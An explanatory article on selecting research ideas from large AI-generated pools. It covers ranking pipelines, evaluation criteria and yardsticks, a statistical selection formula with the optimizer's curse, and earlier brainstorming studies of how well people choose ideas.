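# How well people choose the best ideas from AI-generated pools

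## What it means to choose from an AI-generated pool of ideas

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and write new text in reply to instructions. Researchers have begun to use them to propose research ideas, such as a hypothesis to test or a new method for a known problem. A model can produce hundreds of ideas on a single topic within an hour, far more than a laboratory could try, so someone has to pick a few. The set of ideas they pick from is the candidate pool, and the picking is selection.

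Grant committees and heads of laboratories have always chosen among ideas, but language models change how much work it takes to produce ideas relative to judging them and carrying them out. Two linked studies from Stanford University measured some of this work. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, then paid experts to judge a small share of them, which took about 32 minutes per written-out proposal. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, paid researchers to carry out some of the proposals, which took an average of 103 hours each. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct, but one reader would still need about 106 hours to judge those 200, roughly as long as it takes to carry out one of them. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*,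 surveyed developments up to June 2026 and found a similar imbalance at every stage of research, with models producing plausible work faster than they can show it to be correct.

### The steps from a question to a chosen idea

A person writes the research question and chooses which background papers to include in the prompt, the written instruction to the model. The model then generates ideas. Models repeat themselves a lot, so the next step is to remove duplicates. Software converts each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops any idea whose numbers are too close to those of an earlier one. *TrustResearcher* (2025) describes a system that merges similar ideas instead. When two ideas score above 0.85 on the Jaccard index (the number of elements two sets share, divided by the number of distinct elements in both sets combined), a model rewrites them as one proposal.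 Somebody has to set that threshold, and if it is too low, the system merges unusual ideas into common ones that resemble them.

Screening discards ideas that fail to meet some minimum standard. In the 2024 Stanford study, screening removed a proposal if any of the ten closest published papers already contained it, or if it needed more labour or hardware than an ordinary academic laboratory has. Only about 1% of proposals were removed, so selection depended almost entirely on the ranking.

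Ranking orders the remaining ideas, often through a tournament in which a model compares them two at a time. Google's Co-Scientist, a system for generating hypotheses, works this way. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes one software agent that ranks proposals through simulated debates, another that refines the leaders, and a third that condenses the top ones into an overview for a scientist to review.

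Once a pool of ideas exists, someone chooses which ones to test, and how much that choice matters depends on the cost of testing. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where software can check enormous numbers of candidates at almost no cost. A biologist with money for two experiments therefore needs to select well, while a mathematician with a free checker barely needs to select.

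A person can set the threshold for duplicates, screen the ideas, reorder the machine's list (reranking), make the final choice, or run the test. When they get involved matters because the early steps mostly remove ideas. Someone who first looks at the pool after a machine has ranked it cannot choose an idea that the screen removed, and will probably never read the one ranked 140th.

### Scoring, ranking and committing

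"Judging ideas" can mean scoring them, ranking them, or committing to one. Scoring an idea means grading it on a scale, which a judge can do without seeing any other ideas. Ranking a pool means putting its ideas in order. This requires only comparisons, so a judge who scores every idea two points too high can still rank them perfectly. Committing to an idea means working on it for weeks or months, so a researcher also has to weigh things that aren't in the proposal, such as the group's skills or the project it would displace. A researcher can therefore reasonably give an idea nine out of ten and decide not to pursue it.

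Skill at one kind of selection task, such as comparing ideas, may not carry over to another, such as scoring them. Si and colleagues found that the language models they tried in 2024 were poor at predicting a conference paper's review score directly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time when it was paired with a rejected one. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses comparison alone, training a model to pick which of two ideas will perform better in the hope of shortlisting ideas before anyone implements them. Grading an idea also carries less risk than committing to it. A reviewer who earned $25 for a grade in the 2024 study lost nothing if the idea was bad, whereas someone who commits to a bad idea loses a hundred hours.

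### Criteria that pull apart

The form that Si and colleagues gave their reviewers defined novelty as how far an idea differs from existing work and whether it brings fresh insight. Feasibility meant whether a typical computer-science PhD student could carry out the idea in one to two months, with plentiful access to commercial models but little computing hardware. Expected effectiveness was the likelihood that the idea would beat existing methods, and excitement was the influence it would have if someone carried it out in full. These definitions suit engineering, where people propose methods. When a scientist proposes that a certain protein drives a certain tumour, the claim is either true or false, so the equivalent of expected effectiveness is the probability that the claim is true.

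Reviewers grade excitement by imagining the finished project, so an idea can be very exciting and almost certainly wrong. Feasibility depends on who does the work. Other rubrics also define the criteria differently. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) counts sound logic as part of feasibility and adds groundedness, which is whether each core claim traces back to a specific paper or result. Raters in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) also graded "promise", how worthwhile an idea would be for a researcher or laboratory to pursue, which is closer to asking whether to commit to it. Feasibility grades from different studies therefore are not directly comparable.

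An invented example shows how the criteria conflict. A laboratory wants longer-lived batteries, and a model proposes two ideas. One is to make an established electrode coating slightly thinner, which is easy and will probably help a little. The other is to add a compound that shipbuilders use against rust to the battery fluid. Nobody has tried this in a battery, and it probably won't work, but it would matter a great deal if it did. Suppose the coating gets 2 out of 10 for novelty, 9 for feasibility and 3 for impact, the compound gets 9, 3 and 8, and both get 7 for clarity. *TrustResearcher* uses weights of 0.30 for novelty, 0.25 for feasibility, 0.20 for clarity and 0.25 for impact in its first ranking, so the compound would win by 6.85 to 5.00. If the weight on feasibility rose to 0.50 and the weights on novelty and impact fell to 0.10 and 0.20, the coating would win by 6.7 to 5.4 with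 the same scores. None of the four weights applies to the chance that the idea works.

Judges who give a single overall grade also weight the criteria, but they don't state the weights. In the 2024 study, the overall grade had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.10 with feasibility (1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none). A high grade on one criterion also doesn't imply much about the others. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite MLRC-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents propose and build methods for seven research competitions. The correlation there between how novel a method seemed and how well it performed was −0.06. They correctly add that this does not make the novelty grades wrong, since a method can be new and useless.

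### Yardsticks

To call a choice good or bad, one needs something to hold it against, and researchers have used three yardsticks.

Expert ratings are the cheapest way to judge ideas. They are available immediately and can cover every idea in the pool. But experts rate the ideas before anyone has tried them, so the ratings don't measure results, and experts disagree with each other a good deal. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and found that the two halves agreed 56.1% of the time on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 50% for guessing.

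The results of carrying out an idea are closer to what a researcher wants to know than ratings are, and they can overturn the ratings. When Si and colleagues had people carry out AI ideas, the ideas' scores fell sharply. But carrying out one idea takes a hundred hours, so nobody does it for a whole pool, and the fate of the rejected ideas usually stays unknown. A poor result may also reflect the person who did the work. In that study, the results were still grades from reviewers, who by then had a paper and code to look at. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) instead compared two methods from the same paper by which one had won on more benchmarks, or standard tests. This removes the reviewers' opinion but leaves out every idea that was never published.

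Later impact is how a field responds to an idea over the years, and it is usually measured by citations. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) estimated the later impact of 200 AI-generated ideas, half of them generated with the help of papers from before June 2023. Software searched for similar papers from the following 30 months, and each idea took the score of its best match, 60% of it from citations and 40% from whether the paper had appeared at a leading conference. An idea without a match scored zero. Jiang concedes that this favours ideas close to what people went on to publish, and that a zero may only mean that nobody pursued the idea in time. The citations also belong to someone else's paper, so they partly reflect its execution and how well known its authors are. The model's training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period its ideas were supposed to anticipate, so it may have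 been trained on some of the "future" papers.

Judges can agree on which idea is better and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs of ideas to experts in language technology, five experts to a pair, and asked which idea had performed better. On average, experts sided with the majority of the five 75.1% of the time, but the majority picked the actual winner in only 48.9% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The 75.1% also overstates their agreement, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people guessing at random would match their own majority about 69% of the time. The pairs came from a subset that Wen and colleagues call challenging, and with only 45 of them, the majority's true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%. Whatever the true figure, judges agree when they respond to the same features of a proposal, and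 those features may have little to do with whether it works.

### One judge, several measures

Selection accuracy is how closely a judge's choices match the measure of quality being used. Suppose someone has carried out ten ideas, A to J, and so knows how good each one is. A judge who has seen only the proposals ranks them and may choose three.

| Idea | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
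| Known quality (out of 100) | 90 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 64 | 50 | 41 | 33 | 20 | 12 |
| Judge's place | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The judge picks D, A and E. The best three ideas are A, B and C, so only A is a hit, and the hit rate is 33%. Three ideas drawn at random would have an expected hit rate of 30%, because each has a 3 in 10 chance of being among the best three. So the judge looks barely better than chance. A single hit is weak evidence in any case, since a random draw of three contains at least one of the best three 71% of the time.

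Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the better idea first. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and this judge gets six wrong by ranking D above A, B and C; E above B and C; and H above G. Its pairwise accuracy is 39 out of 45, or 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between the judge's order and the true order is 0.85.

So the same person scores very poorly on hit rate but very well on average quality. The hit rate counts near misses such as D and E as failures. The three chosen ideas average 74.7 in quality, compared with 54 for a random draw and 83.3 for the best possible three.

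A second judge might put A, B and C on top and rank the other seven in exactly reverse order. This judge's hit rate is 100% and pairwise accuracy is 53%. A laboratory that wants three ideas would do better with the second judge. A laboratory that wants to cut the pool from ten to five before a closer look would do better with the first, who keeps exactly the best five, while the second keeps I and J instead of D and E. Pairwise accuracy alone is not enough to predict how good the top three will be.

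### When a preference is a bias

A cue is anything a judge can see before the result is in, such as the polish of the writing or how close the idea is to the judge's own work. Psychologists who study judgement often use Egon Brunswik's lens model, which separates a cue's correlation with the truth from its correlation with people's judgements. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates the model with an observer who guesses people's ages. Grey hair has some correlation with both real age and the guesses, but the two correlations can differ. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies the model to nurses, comparing the clinical signs they rely on with the signs that track a patient's actual risk.

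A judge is biased when they give a cue more weight than its power to predict the yardstick warrants. Suppose that, among otherwise similar ideas, familiar ones turn out half a point better after execution on a ten-point scale. A judge who rates familiar ideas half a point higher is using information, but one who rates them two points higher has a bias of a point and a half, even though the preference has some basis in fact.

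Evidence from grant reviewing is mixed on how much familiarity should count. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that evaluators at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the information helped at least as much as the bias hurt. According to the American Economic Association's account of the study, Li treated a reviewer as close to a project when the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Familiarity can also hurt an applicant. Evaluators in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* gave lower scores to proposals near their own expertise, by a point or more out of ten, and also marked down the most novel proposals.

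How well people appear to choose also depends on how the ideas are scored. Jiang's score is higher for ideas that resemble what people later published, so a preference for familiar ideas may well look justified by that measure. If the ideas were judged by their results once carried out, the same preference might turn out to be mere habit.

### Two ways to divide the work

People can select from a large pool of AI-generated ideas, or they can generate ideas themselves and have AI critique them. ScholarEval, one of the tools that Zhang and colleagues review, supports the second arrangement by giving feedback, with evidence, on a proposal's soundness and contribution. The pool is small in this arrangement because people take a long time to write ideas (5.5 hours each on average in the 2024 Stanford study), and they use their judgement mainly to decide which criticisms to heed.

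Comparing human and machine ideas is difficult because the number of ideas each side generates and the way it selects among them determine which ones evaluators see. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report both. The 2024 study compared the top picks from thousands of machine ideas with one idea from each human writer, and most of the writers came up with theirs on the spot.

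## The arithmetic of picking the best of many

A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent idea, but the judge still has to recognise it. A short formula shows how much pool size and the judge's skill each contribute to the quality of the chosen idea, under a few simplifying assumptions about how ideas vary and how judges err.

### The selection formula

Suppose the quality of ideas in a pool follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s, which measures how widely quality varies around its average. A judge scores each idea and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the idea's true quality plus an error. The errors also follow a normal distribution, with an average of zero, and are independent of quality. The correlation between scores and quality is r.

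The derivation has two steps. First, take any single idea whose score is z standard deviations above the average score. Its quality is, on average, r × s × z above the pool's average. With r = 1 the idea is exactly as good as it looks, and with r = 0 the score carries no information, so the best guess is that the idea is average. Second, the N scores are N independent draws from a bell curve, and the highest of N such draws lies on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean. Putting m(N) in place of z gives the expected quality of the winner, measured from the pool's average:

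r × s × m(N)

The table works this out for s = 1. The column for m(N) is also the result for a perfect judge.

| Ideas scored (N) | m(N) | Winner's quality, r = 0.3 | Winner's quality, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.82 | 1.65 |
| 4,000 | 3.62 | 1.09 | 2.17 |

Doubling r doubles the result. Multiplying the pool by twenty, from 200 ideas to 4,000, raises the result by only about a third. A judge with r = 0.3 would need a pool of roughly 30 million ideas to do as well as a judge with r = 0.6 does with 200.

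*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula and identifies it with the breeder's equation, which geneticists use to predict how much a herd or crop improves when only the best are bred. Under the same assumptions, the paper shows that pairwise accuracy equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A judge with r = 0.3 therefore picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time, and a judge with r = 0.6 does so 70% of the time, but the second judge's pick from a pool has twice the expected quality. In the paper's own example, a judge with 61.5% pairwise accuracy has to score 907 candidates to match what a judge with 79.4% gets from eight. An earlier study reported the lower figure for a language model choosing between machine-learning programs. Lee and colleagues measured the higher one, on a different set of pairs, for ForeCritic, a model they trained for that choice.

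### Better judging or a bigger pool

For a laboratory, the choice between these two improvements depends largely on reading time. At the pace of the Stanford reviewers, one reader with r = 0.3 needs about 106 hours to score 200 ideas, and the top-scored idea has an expected quality of 0.82. Scoring 4,000 ideas takes the same reader more than 2,100 hours and raises the expected quality to 1.09. If six such readers all score the 200 ideas and their errors are independent, the average of their scores has r = 0.61. That takes 640 hours in total and raises the expected quality to about 1.7.

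Averaging helps more when readers judge independently, because it cancels the errors that differ from reader to reader but leaves the ones they share, such as a weakness for confident prose. If half the variance of their errors is common to all six, the average reaches only r = 0.38 and the expected quality drops to 1.05. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2009) describes two ways in which a group loses its independence. People tend to favour their own ideas, and high-status members pull others' opinions towards their own.

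### The optimizer's curse

The winning idea's score tends to overstate its value. When r = 0.6 and s = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.67, because the judge's errors add to the real differences between ideas. The highest of 200 scores is therefore about 4.6 above the average (2.75 × 1.67), while the idea's value is 1.65 above the average. The other 2.9 is error. This happens even when the judge's errors average zero across the whole pool, because picking the highest score favours ideas whose errors happened to be large and positive.

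The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in "The Optimizer's Curse," a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. They simulated a choice among three options, each with an estimated value that was off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in the simulation. When the three options are equally good, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. When each option is better than the next by 1, the excess is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22) and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When the gap is 3, the excess is only 0.07. So the curse is worst when many options are about equally good, which is likely in a pool of 200 ideas on one topic.

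Overstating the winner's value is a separate problem from choosing the wrong winner. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of randomized experiments, distinguishes how far the winner's estimate exceeds its own true value from how far it exceeds the true value of the best option. In the example above, the best of the 200 ideas is worth 2.75 on average. The winning score of 4.58 exceeds the chosen idea's true value by 2.93 and the best idea's by 1.83. The difference, 1.10, is the value the laboratory loses by not picking the best idea.

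The overstatement can be large even when the chosen option is nearly as good as the best one. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives an example with eight language model configurations ranked by accuracy on 64 test questions. The winner's measured accuracy was about 3.1 percentage points too high, but its true accuracy was only 0.44 points below that of the best configuration.

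One can correct a winner's score by shrinking it towards the average. In the normal model the right factor is r², so a score of 4.58 at r = 0.6 becomes 0.36 × 4.58, or 1.65. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the same rule for citations, where the most cited paper's expected scientific value is r² times its citation score. Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the order unchanged, so the laboratory picks the same idea. But it may decide that an idea worth 1.65 doesn't justify a hundred hours of work, even if one worth 4.58 would.

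The order can change if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one reviewer scores an idea 4 points above average, while eight reviewers give a second idea a mean score 2 points above average. If quality has a variance of 1 and each reviewer's error has an independent variance of 4, the first idea's expected quality is 0.8 above average and the second's is 1.33 above. The laboratory should choose the second idea despite its lower score.

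A minimum score has a similar effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. When error makes the change look like an improvement, the measurement is too favourable by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so a real loss of 1 looks like a gain of 0.53. A laboratory that pursues every idea above some score will accept some bad ideas because of measurement error, especially if most of the ideas are bad.

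Having an independent judge score the winner removes the overstatement, because the second judge's errors played no part in the choice. In the running example, the second score would average 1.65, down from 4.58, even though the idea had not become any worse. For the same reason, reviewers' scores should fall somewhat after researchers carry out their top picks, even if the work goes perfectly.

### Polish in the judge's score

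Suppose the judge also rewards polished writing, giving one extra point for each point of polish, and that polish is unrelated to quality. If r is 0.6 without this bias, it falls to 0.51 when polish varies across the pool as much as quality does, and to 0.38 when polish varies twice as much as quality. In the second case, the top-scored of 200 ideas is on average 1.05 standard deviations above the pool's average in quality, instead of 1.65. It is 2.1 standard deviations above average in polish, so the judge has mostly selected for good writing.

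The same judge can therefore have a high r with one pool and a low r with another. If every idea were equally polished, all would get the same bonus, so it wouldn't affect the ranking and r would return to 0.6. A laboratory could try to achieve this by having one model rewrite all the proposals in the same plain style, as long as the rewriting kept the content intact.

### Why the spread of a pool matters

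Girotra and colleagues judge innovation by the best idea selected, since a company looking for a new product would rather have twenty bad ideas and one outstanding one than twenty-one good ones. They name four things that determine how good the selected ideas are: the average quality of the pool, the number of ideas, the variance in their quality, and the group's ability to tell good from bad. To show why variance matters, they compare a pool in which every idea rates 5 out of 10 with one in which half rate 9 and half rate 1. Both average 5, but a competent judge will pick a 9 from the second pool.

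Spread raises the expected quality of the winner in two ways. The result is proportional to s, and a larger s also raises r, because a judge's errors matter less when the ideas differ more. If the pool's spread is halved and the judge's errors stay the same size, a judge with r = 0.6 falls to r = 0.35, and the expected quality of the winner falls from 1.65 to 0.48. The average idea in the narrower pool would have to be better by 1.17, more than two of that pool's own standard deviations, to compensate. A model that writes uniformly sensible ideas may therefore produce a pool that looks better on average but gives a worse winner.

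Girotra and colleagues tested their account on 44 students from a product design course, who invented products for student life in groups of four. In the team condition, members worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid condition, they worked alone for ten minutes and then together for twenty. A panel of 41 MBA students rated every idea's business value from 1 to 10. The hybrid groups produced about 28 ideas each, compared with 12 for the teams. Their average idea was rated slightly higher (4.79 against 4.52), and their best five ideas were rated much higher (6.03 against 5.18).

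The hybrid groups' advantage disappeared, however, when each group chose its own top five. The hybrid groups' choices averaged 4.63 and the teams' 4.77, a difference that is not statistically significant. The groups' rankings correlated only weakly with the panel's (0.16 for hybrid groups and 0.08 for teams). When students from the target market rated how likely they were to buy each product, the hybrid groups kept about a third of their lead, 0.32 of a point out of 0.90. The groups had only five minutes to choose and were judging their own ideas, so this is a hard test of selection. Even so, the result matches the formula's prediction that when r is low, most of the value of the extra ideas is lost in choosing.

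### Near-duplicates and the effective size of a pool

The formula treats each idea as a separate draw. A judge who reacts to near-copies in the same way learns nothing from the extra copies, so a pool of 4,000 ideas with only 200 distinct ones has an effective size of 200.

Ideas that aren't copies can still share a premise, a method or a set of background papers, which makes their quality rise and fall together. The shared part raises or lowers the whole pool and can't help anyone choose within it. If the quality of any two ideas has a correlation of 0.5, the gain from selection is multiplied by √0.5, or about 0.71. A perfect judge then gains about as much from 200 such ideas as from 24 independent ones, and about as much from 4,000 as from 115. If the shared premise is false, all 4,000 ideas may be bad, including the best one.

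### Does the formula hold for real choices?

Under the normal model, a perfect judge gains s × m(N) and an imperfect one gains r times as much, so a judge should capture a share r of the possible gain. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts and checked its picks against stored reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the reference scores, and its picks captured 21% of the possible gain, somewhat less than the predicted 27%. Five other models, tested on up to 500 prompts each, had correlations from 0.23 to 0.70, and each captured a share within about six percentage points of its own r. The formula worked well as an approximation here, though these were chatbot answers rather than research ideas.

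The study also shows how easy it is to use the wrong r. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference when all prompts were pooled. Most of that came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help someone choose among answers to one prompt. A single correlation for research ideas from several topics will have the same problem if the topics differ in average quality.

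Tied scores also lowered the gain. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied, and choosing within a tie is random. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly, and the share of the possible gain it achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Both figures are inflated because 500 of the pairs matched a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one.

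### Rare successes and heavy tails

If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 is only about a third further above the average than the best of 200. Research ideas may not follow that pattern. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites a project in which about 5,000 distinct machine-generated ideas led to 21 genuine innovations, a success rate of 0.4%. Suppose that a judge facing such a pool can tell a success from a failure 70% of the time, and that the scores for each group follow a bell curve. The top-scored of 200 ideas will be a success about 2.5% of the time, six times the rate for a random pick. A shortlist of the top ten would contain fewer than one in five of the successes in the pool.

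Quality can also vary by degrees and have a heavy tail, with extreme values far more common than under a bell curve. The appendix to Girotra and colleagues' paper uses a family of distributions that allows for this, and in the heavy-tailed cases the best idea improves roughly as a power of N. With an exponent of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, going from 200 ideas to 4,000 multiplies the best idea's lead over the average by 2.8, compared with 1.3 under a bell curve. Very large pools are then much more valuable, but only to a judge who can tell an extraordinary idea from a good one. The correlation r is a poor measure of that ability because it mostly reflects how well the judge sorts ordinary ideas. A reviewer whose scale stops at 10 may also give the good idea and the extraordinary one the same score of 10.

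### Picking several ideas

Laboratories often try more than one idea. With r = 0.6, the ten top-scored of 200 ideas have an average quality of 1.22, below the first pick's 1.65. But a laboratory that tests all ten can keep the best one, which has an average quality of about 2.5 if the tests reveal true quality. With r = 0.3 the best of the ten averages about 2.1, and the best of ten ideas drawn at random averages 1.54. Doubling r from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 0.82 when the laboratory can try one idea but about 0.4 when it can try ten, because testing corrects many of the judge's mistakes.

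*Too Late to Prune* (2026) uses the same reasoning for teams that kept two ideas each. Teams that had AI help early in their search drew on about 23 ideas, compared with six or seven for control teams. Simulated draws from a bell curve gave an advantage as large as the one observed. The simulation assumes that teams screen perfectly and that AI ideas are as good as people's own. With screening at r = 0.3, it would produce less than a third of the advantage, so the match may be a coincidence in which teams screened worse than assumed but the AI ideas were better.

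Finding the single best idea is much harder than finding a good one. Lee and colleagues consider a knockout tournament, in which the loser of each comparison drops out. With 256 ideas there are eight rounds, and if the best idea has a 70% chance of winning each match, it wins all eight only 6% of the time. In practice the best idea should win more often than that, since most of its opponents are clearly worse, but each added round is another chance for it to be eliminated.

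### When testing is cheap

If idea quality is normally distributed, a laboratory that could test every idea accurately at no cost could expect its best idea to be 2.75 standard deviations above average with 200 ideas and 3.62 with 4,000, and generating more would always help. Most fields are far from being able to test ideas this way. *Jr. AI Scientist* tried about ten ideas for each paper it aimed to improve on, and one of them worked. The paper considers testing ideas in large numbers too expensive for many academic laboratories.

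Machine-learning programs are a middle case, since software can test them but a run may take hours. Lee and colleagues took three AI agents that write such programs and used ForeCritic to make choices the agents had made by running the programs or asking a language model. The average time per task fell by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, and the average scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals or rose. There were only ten tasks, with one run of each. A weaker selector, right on 56% of pairs (an r of about 0.19), lowered the final scores of all three agents, so a selector can replace most of the testing only if it is accurate enough.

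A cheap test can also mislead, because a test, like a judge, has its own r. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, apply decision theory to drug discovery, where the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 despite huge technical gains. They argue that either something must have reversed those gains or many of them were illusory. The formula suggests one way this could happen. If a faster laboratory test predicts patients' responses less well than the slower one it replaced, the loss from the lower r can outweigh the gain from testing more compounds.

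## How well people chose ideas before generative AI

Research on brainstorming is a natural place to look for a value of r, the judge's skill in the selection formula. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, claimed that people who list more ideas will have more good ones, and so will choose a better one. Psychologists have confirmed the first part many times. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe, for example, reported in 1987 a correlation of 0.82 between the number of ideas people produced and the number of good ones. Until the early 2000s, almost nobody had tested whether people with more ideas also choose better ones, which depends on recognising their good ideas.

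### More ideas without better choices

Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, reported eight brainstorming experiments with students, who chose ideas in six of them. The first was also the basis of a journal article, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), *Productivity is not enough*. In that experiment, 138 students in groups of three listed ways to improve teaching in their psychology department. About half the groups talked together. In the others, called nominal groups, the three members worked in separate rooms and the researchers later combined their lists. Each talking group then chose its four best ideas, and each member of a nominal group chose four from their own list. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility, without knowing which kind of group it came from. A second rater scored a tenth of the ideas and agreed fairly well with the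 first (intraclass correlations of 0.77 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Nominal groups produced about 57 distinct ideas and talking groups about 27. Nominal groups had 13 good ideas, meaning ideas that scored above average on both scales, and talking groups had four. Yet the two kinds of group chose favourite ideas that scored about the same, and neither kind's favourites scored significantly better than its average idea. The students could have done as well by choosing at random. They were still happy with their choices, rating their satisfaction 7.4 out of 9 in talking groups and 6.6 in nominal groups.

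This is a weak test of pool size because nobody in a nominal group saw the combined list. Each person chose from about 20 ideas of their own, so the talking groups had slightly more to choose from. The correlations across groups are better evidence. The number of good ideas a group had was almost uncorrelated with the originality (0.02) or feasibility (0.09) of the ideas it chose. But the analysis included only 42 groups, so a true correlation of 0.3 would be hard to rule out. The ideas also scored low on originality, averaging about 1.5 on a scale that starts at 1. At least three quarters of them must have scored 1 or 2, so choosing well could make little difference.

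Rietzschel describes two other experiments that did let people choose from the combined list, with conflicting results. In Putman and Paulus (2003), groups of three who had worked apart came together to pick five ideas, and their picks were more original than those of groups who had talked throughout. In Faure (2004), each member picked five favourites from the whole list, and the group then settled on three. Groups who had worked apart again had more original ideas to choose from, but their final three were no better.

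Putman and Paulus also compared the five chosen ideas with the five best available ones, and the chosen ideas scored between 60% and 70% as high. Picking at random can do as well on a scale that starts at 1. If a pool's average idea scores 2 and its best five average 3, random picks will score 67% as high on average.

### What the students were choosing for

Rietzschel first suspected that the students hadn't known what counted as a good idea. He asked 30 other students to each choose the best four ideas from a list someone else had written, and told half of them that a good choice meant original and feasible ideas. Those students reported relying on originality far more than the others (3.8 against 1.7 out of 5), but their choices were no more original. Attachment to their own ideas can't explain the poor result, because they hadn't written the list.

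He then considered whether people overlook ideas that don't stand out at first. In another experiment, 55 students each wrote a list of ideas and chose one. Some began by marking the ideas worth considering, and others by crossing out the ones that weren't. Crossing out left about ten ideas to choose from, compared with about six for marking, but the final choices were no better. Telling students to look for ideas that were both original and feasible didn't help either.

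The remaining explanation was that the two criteria pulled people in opposite directions. Rietzschel gave 85 students the same 50 ideas about teaching and asked half of them for the four "best" and the other half for the four "most creative". In a further experiment, 102 students wrote their own lists and chose one idea each. He told half of them to aim for originality throughout and the other half to draw on their experience as students. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe appear to have published this experiment in 2014 in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*.

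The table compares the average score of the ideas people could choose from with that of the ideas they chose. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The first two rows come from the experiment with groups of three, and the third comes from an experiment in which pairs of students listed ways to stay healthy. The study of 30 students is missing because its averages were not reported.

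| Pool | Instruction | Originality: pool, choice | Feasibility: pool, choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own list (nominal groups) | Best | 1.56, 1.50 | 3.69, 3.85 |
| Group's list (talking groups) | Best | 1.40, 1.55 | 3.94, 3.77 |
| Health ideas (pairs) | Best | 2.04, 1.68* | 4.22, 4.37* |
| Own list (55 students) | Best, with or without criteria | 2.14, 2.29 | 3.08, 3.20 |
| 50 ideas from others | Best | 2.18, 1.96* | 2.94, 3.00 |
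| 50 ideas from others | Most creative | 2.18, 2.78* | 2.94, 2.79 |
| Own list (102 students) | Use your experience | 2.19, 2.12 | 3.36, 3.28 |
| Own list (102 students) | Be original | 2.31, 2.64* | 3.27, 3.17 |

Asking for creative or original ideas clearly changed what people chose. Students who looked for the most creative of the 50 ideas chose ones that averaged 0.60 points above the pool's average originality, while those who looked for the best chose ones that averaged 0.22 points below it. The four most original ideas in a pool of 50 should average about 1.8 standard deviations above the pool's average. If the scores had a standard deviation of about one point, a figure Rietzschel doesn't give, the students who looked for creative ideas had an r for originality of about a third, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

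The students who chose creative ideas gained originality with little loss of feasibility. The loss was significant only if they had rated all 50 ideas before choosing. Rating the ideas first didn't improve the choices in either originality or feasibility.

### Feasible, or simply wanted?

Rietzschel concluded that people have a bias against originality, which he says you could equally call a bias in favour of feasibility. In their 2014 review of the research, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel also wrote that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. The students' reports of how they chose fit this account. In the experiment with 50 ideas, students who said they tried harder to pick the best ideas also said they tried harder to pick feasible ones (a correlation of 0.64) and desirable ones (0.70). Those who aimed more for originality aimed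 less for feasibility (−0.40).

The chosen ideas are weaker evidence that people favour feasible ideas. If people did, their choices should score above the pool's average for feasibility, but among the rows where people looked for the best ideas, only the health experiment shows a significant rise, and the talking groups' choices scored slightly below the average. The students seem to have followed their own wishes more than feasibility as the rater scored it. In three of the experiments, students who had been left to pick the best ideas or to use their experience averaged more than 4 out of 5 when asked whether they had picked ideas they wanted to see implemented. Video recordings show that many of the talking groups' discussions were about particular complaints against teachers and courses.

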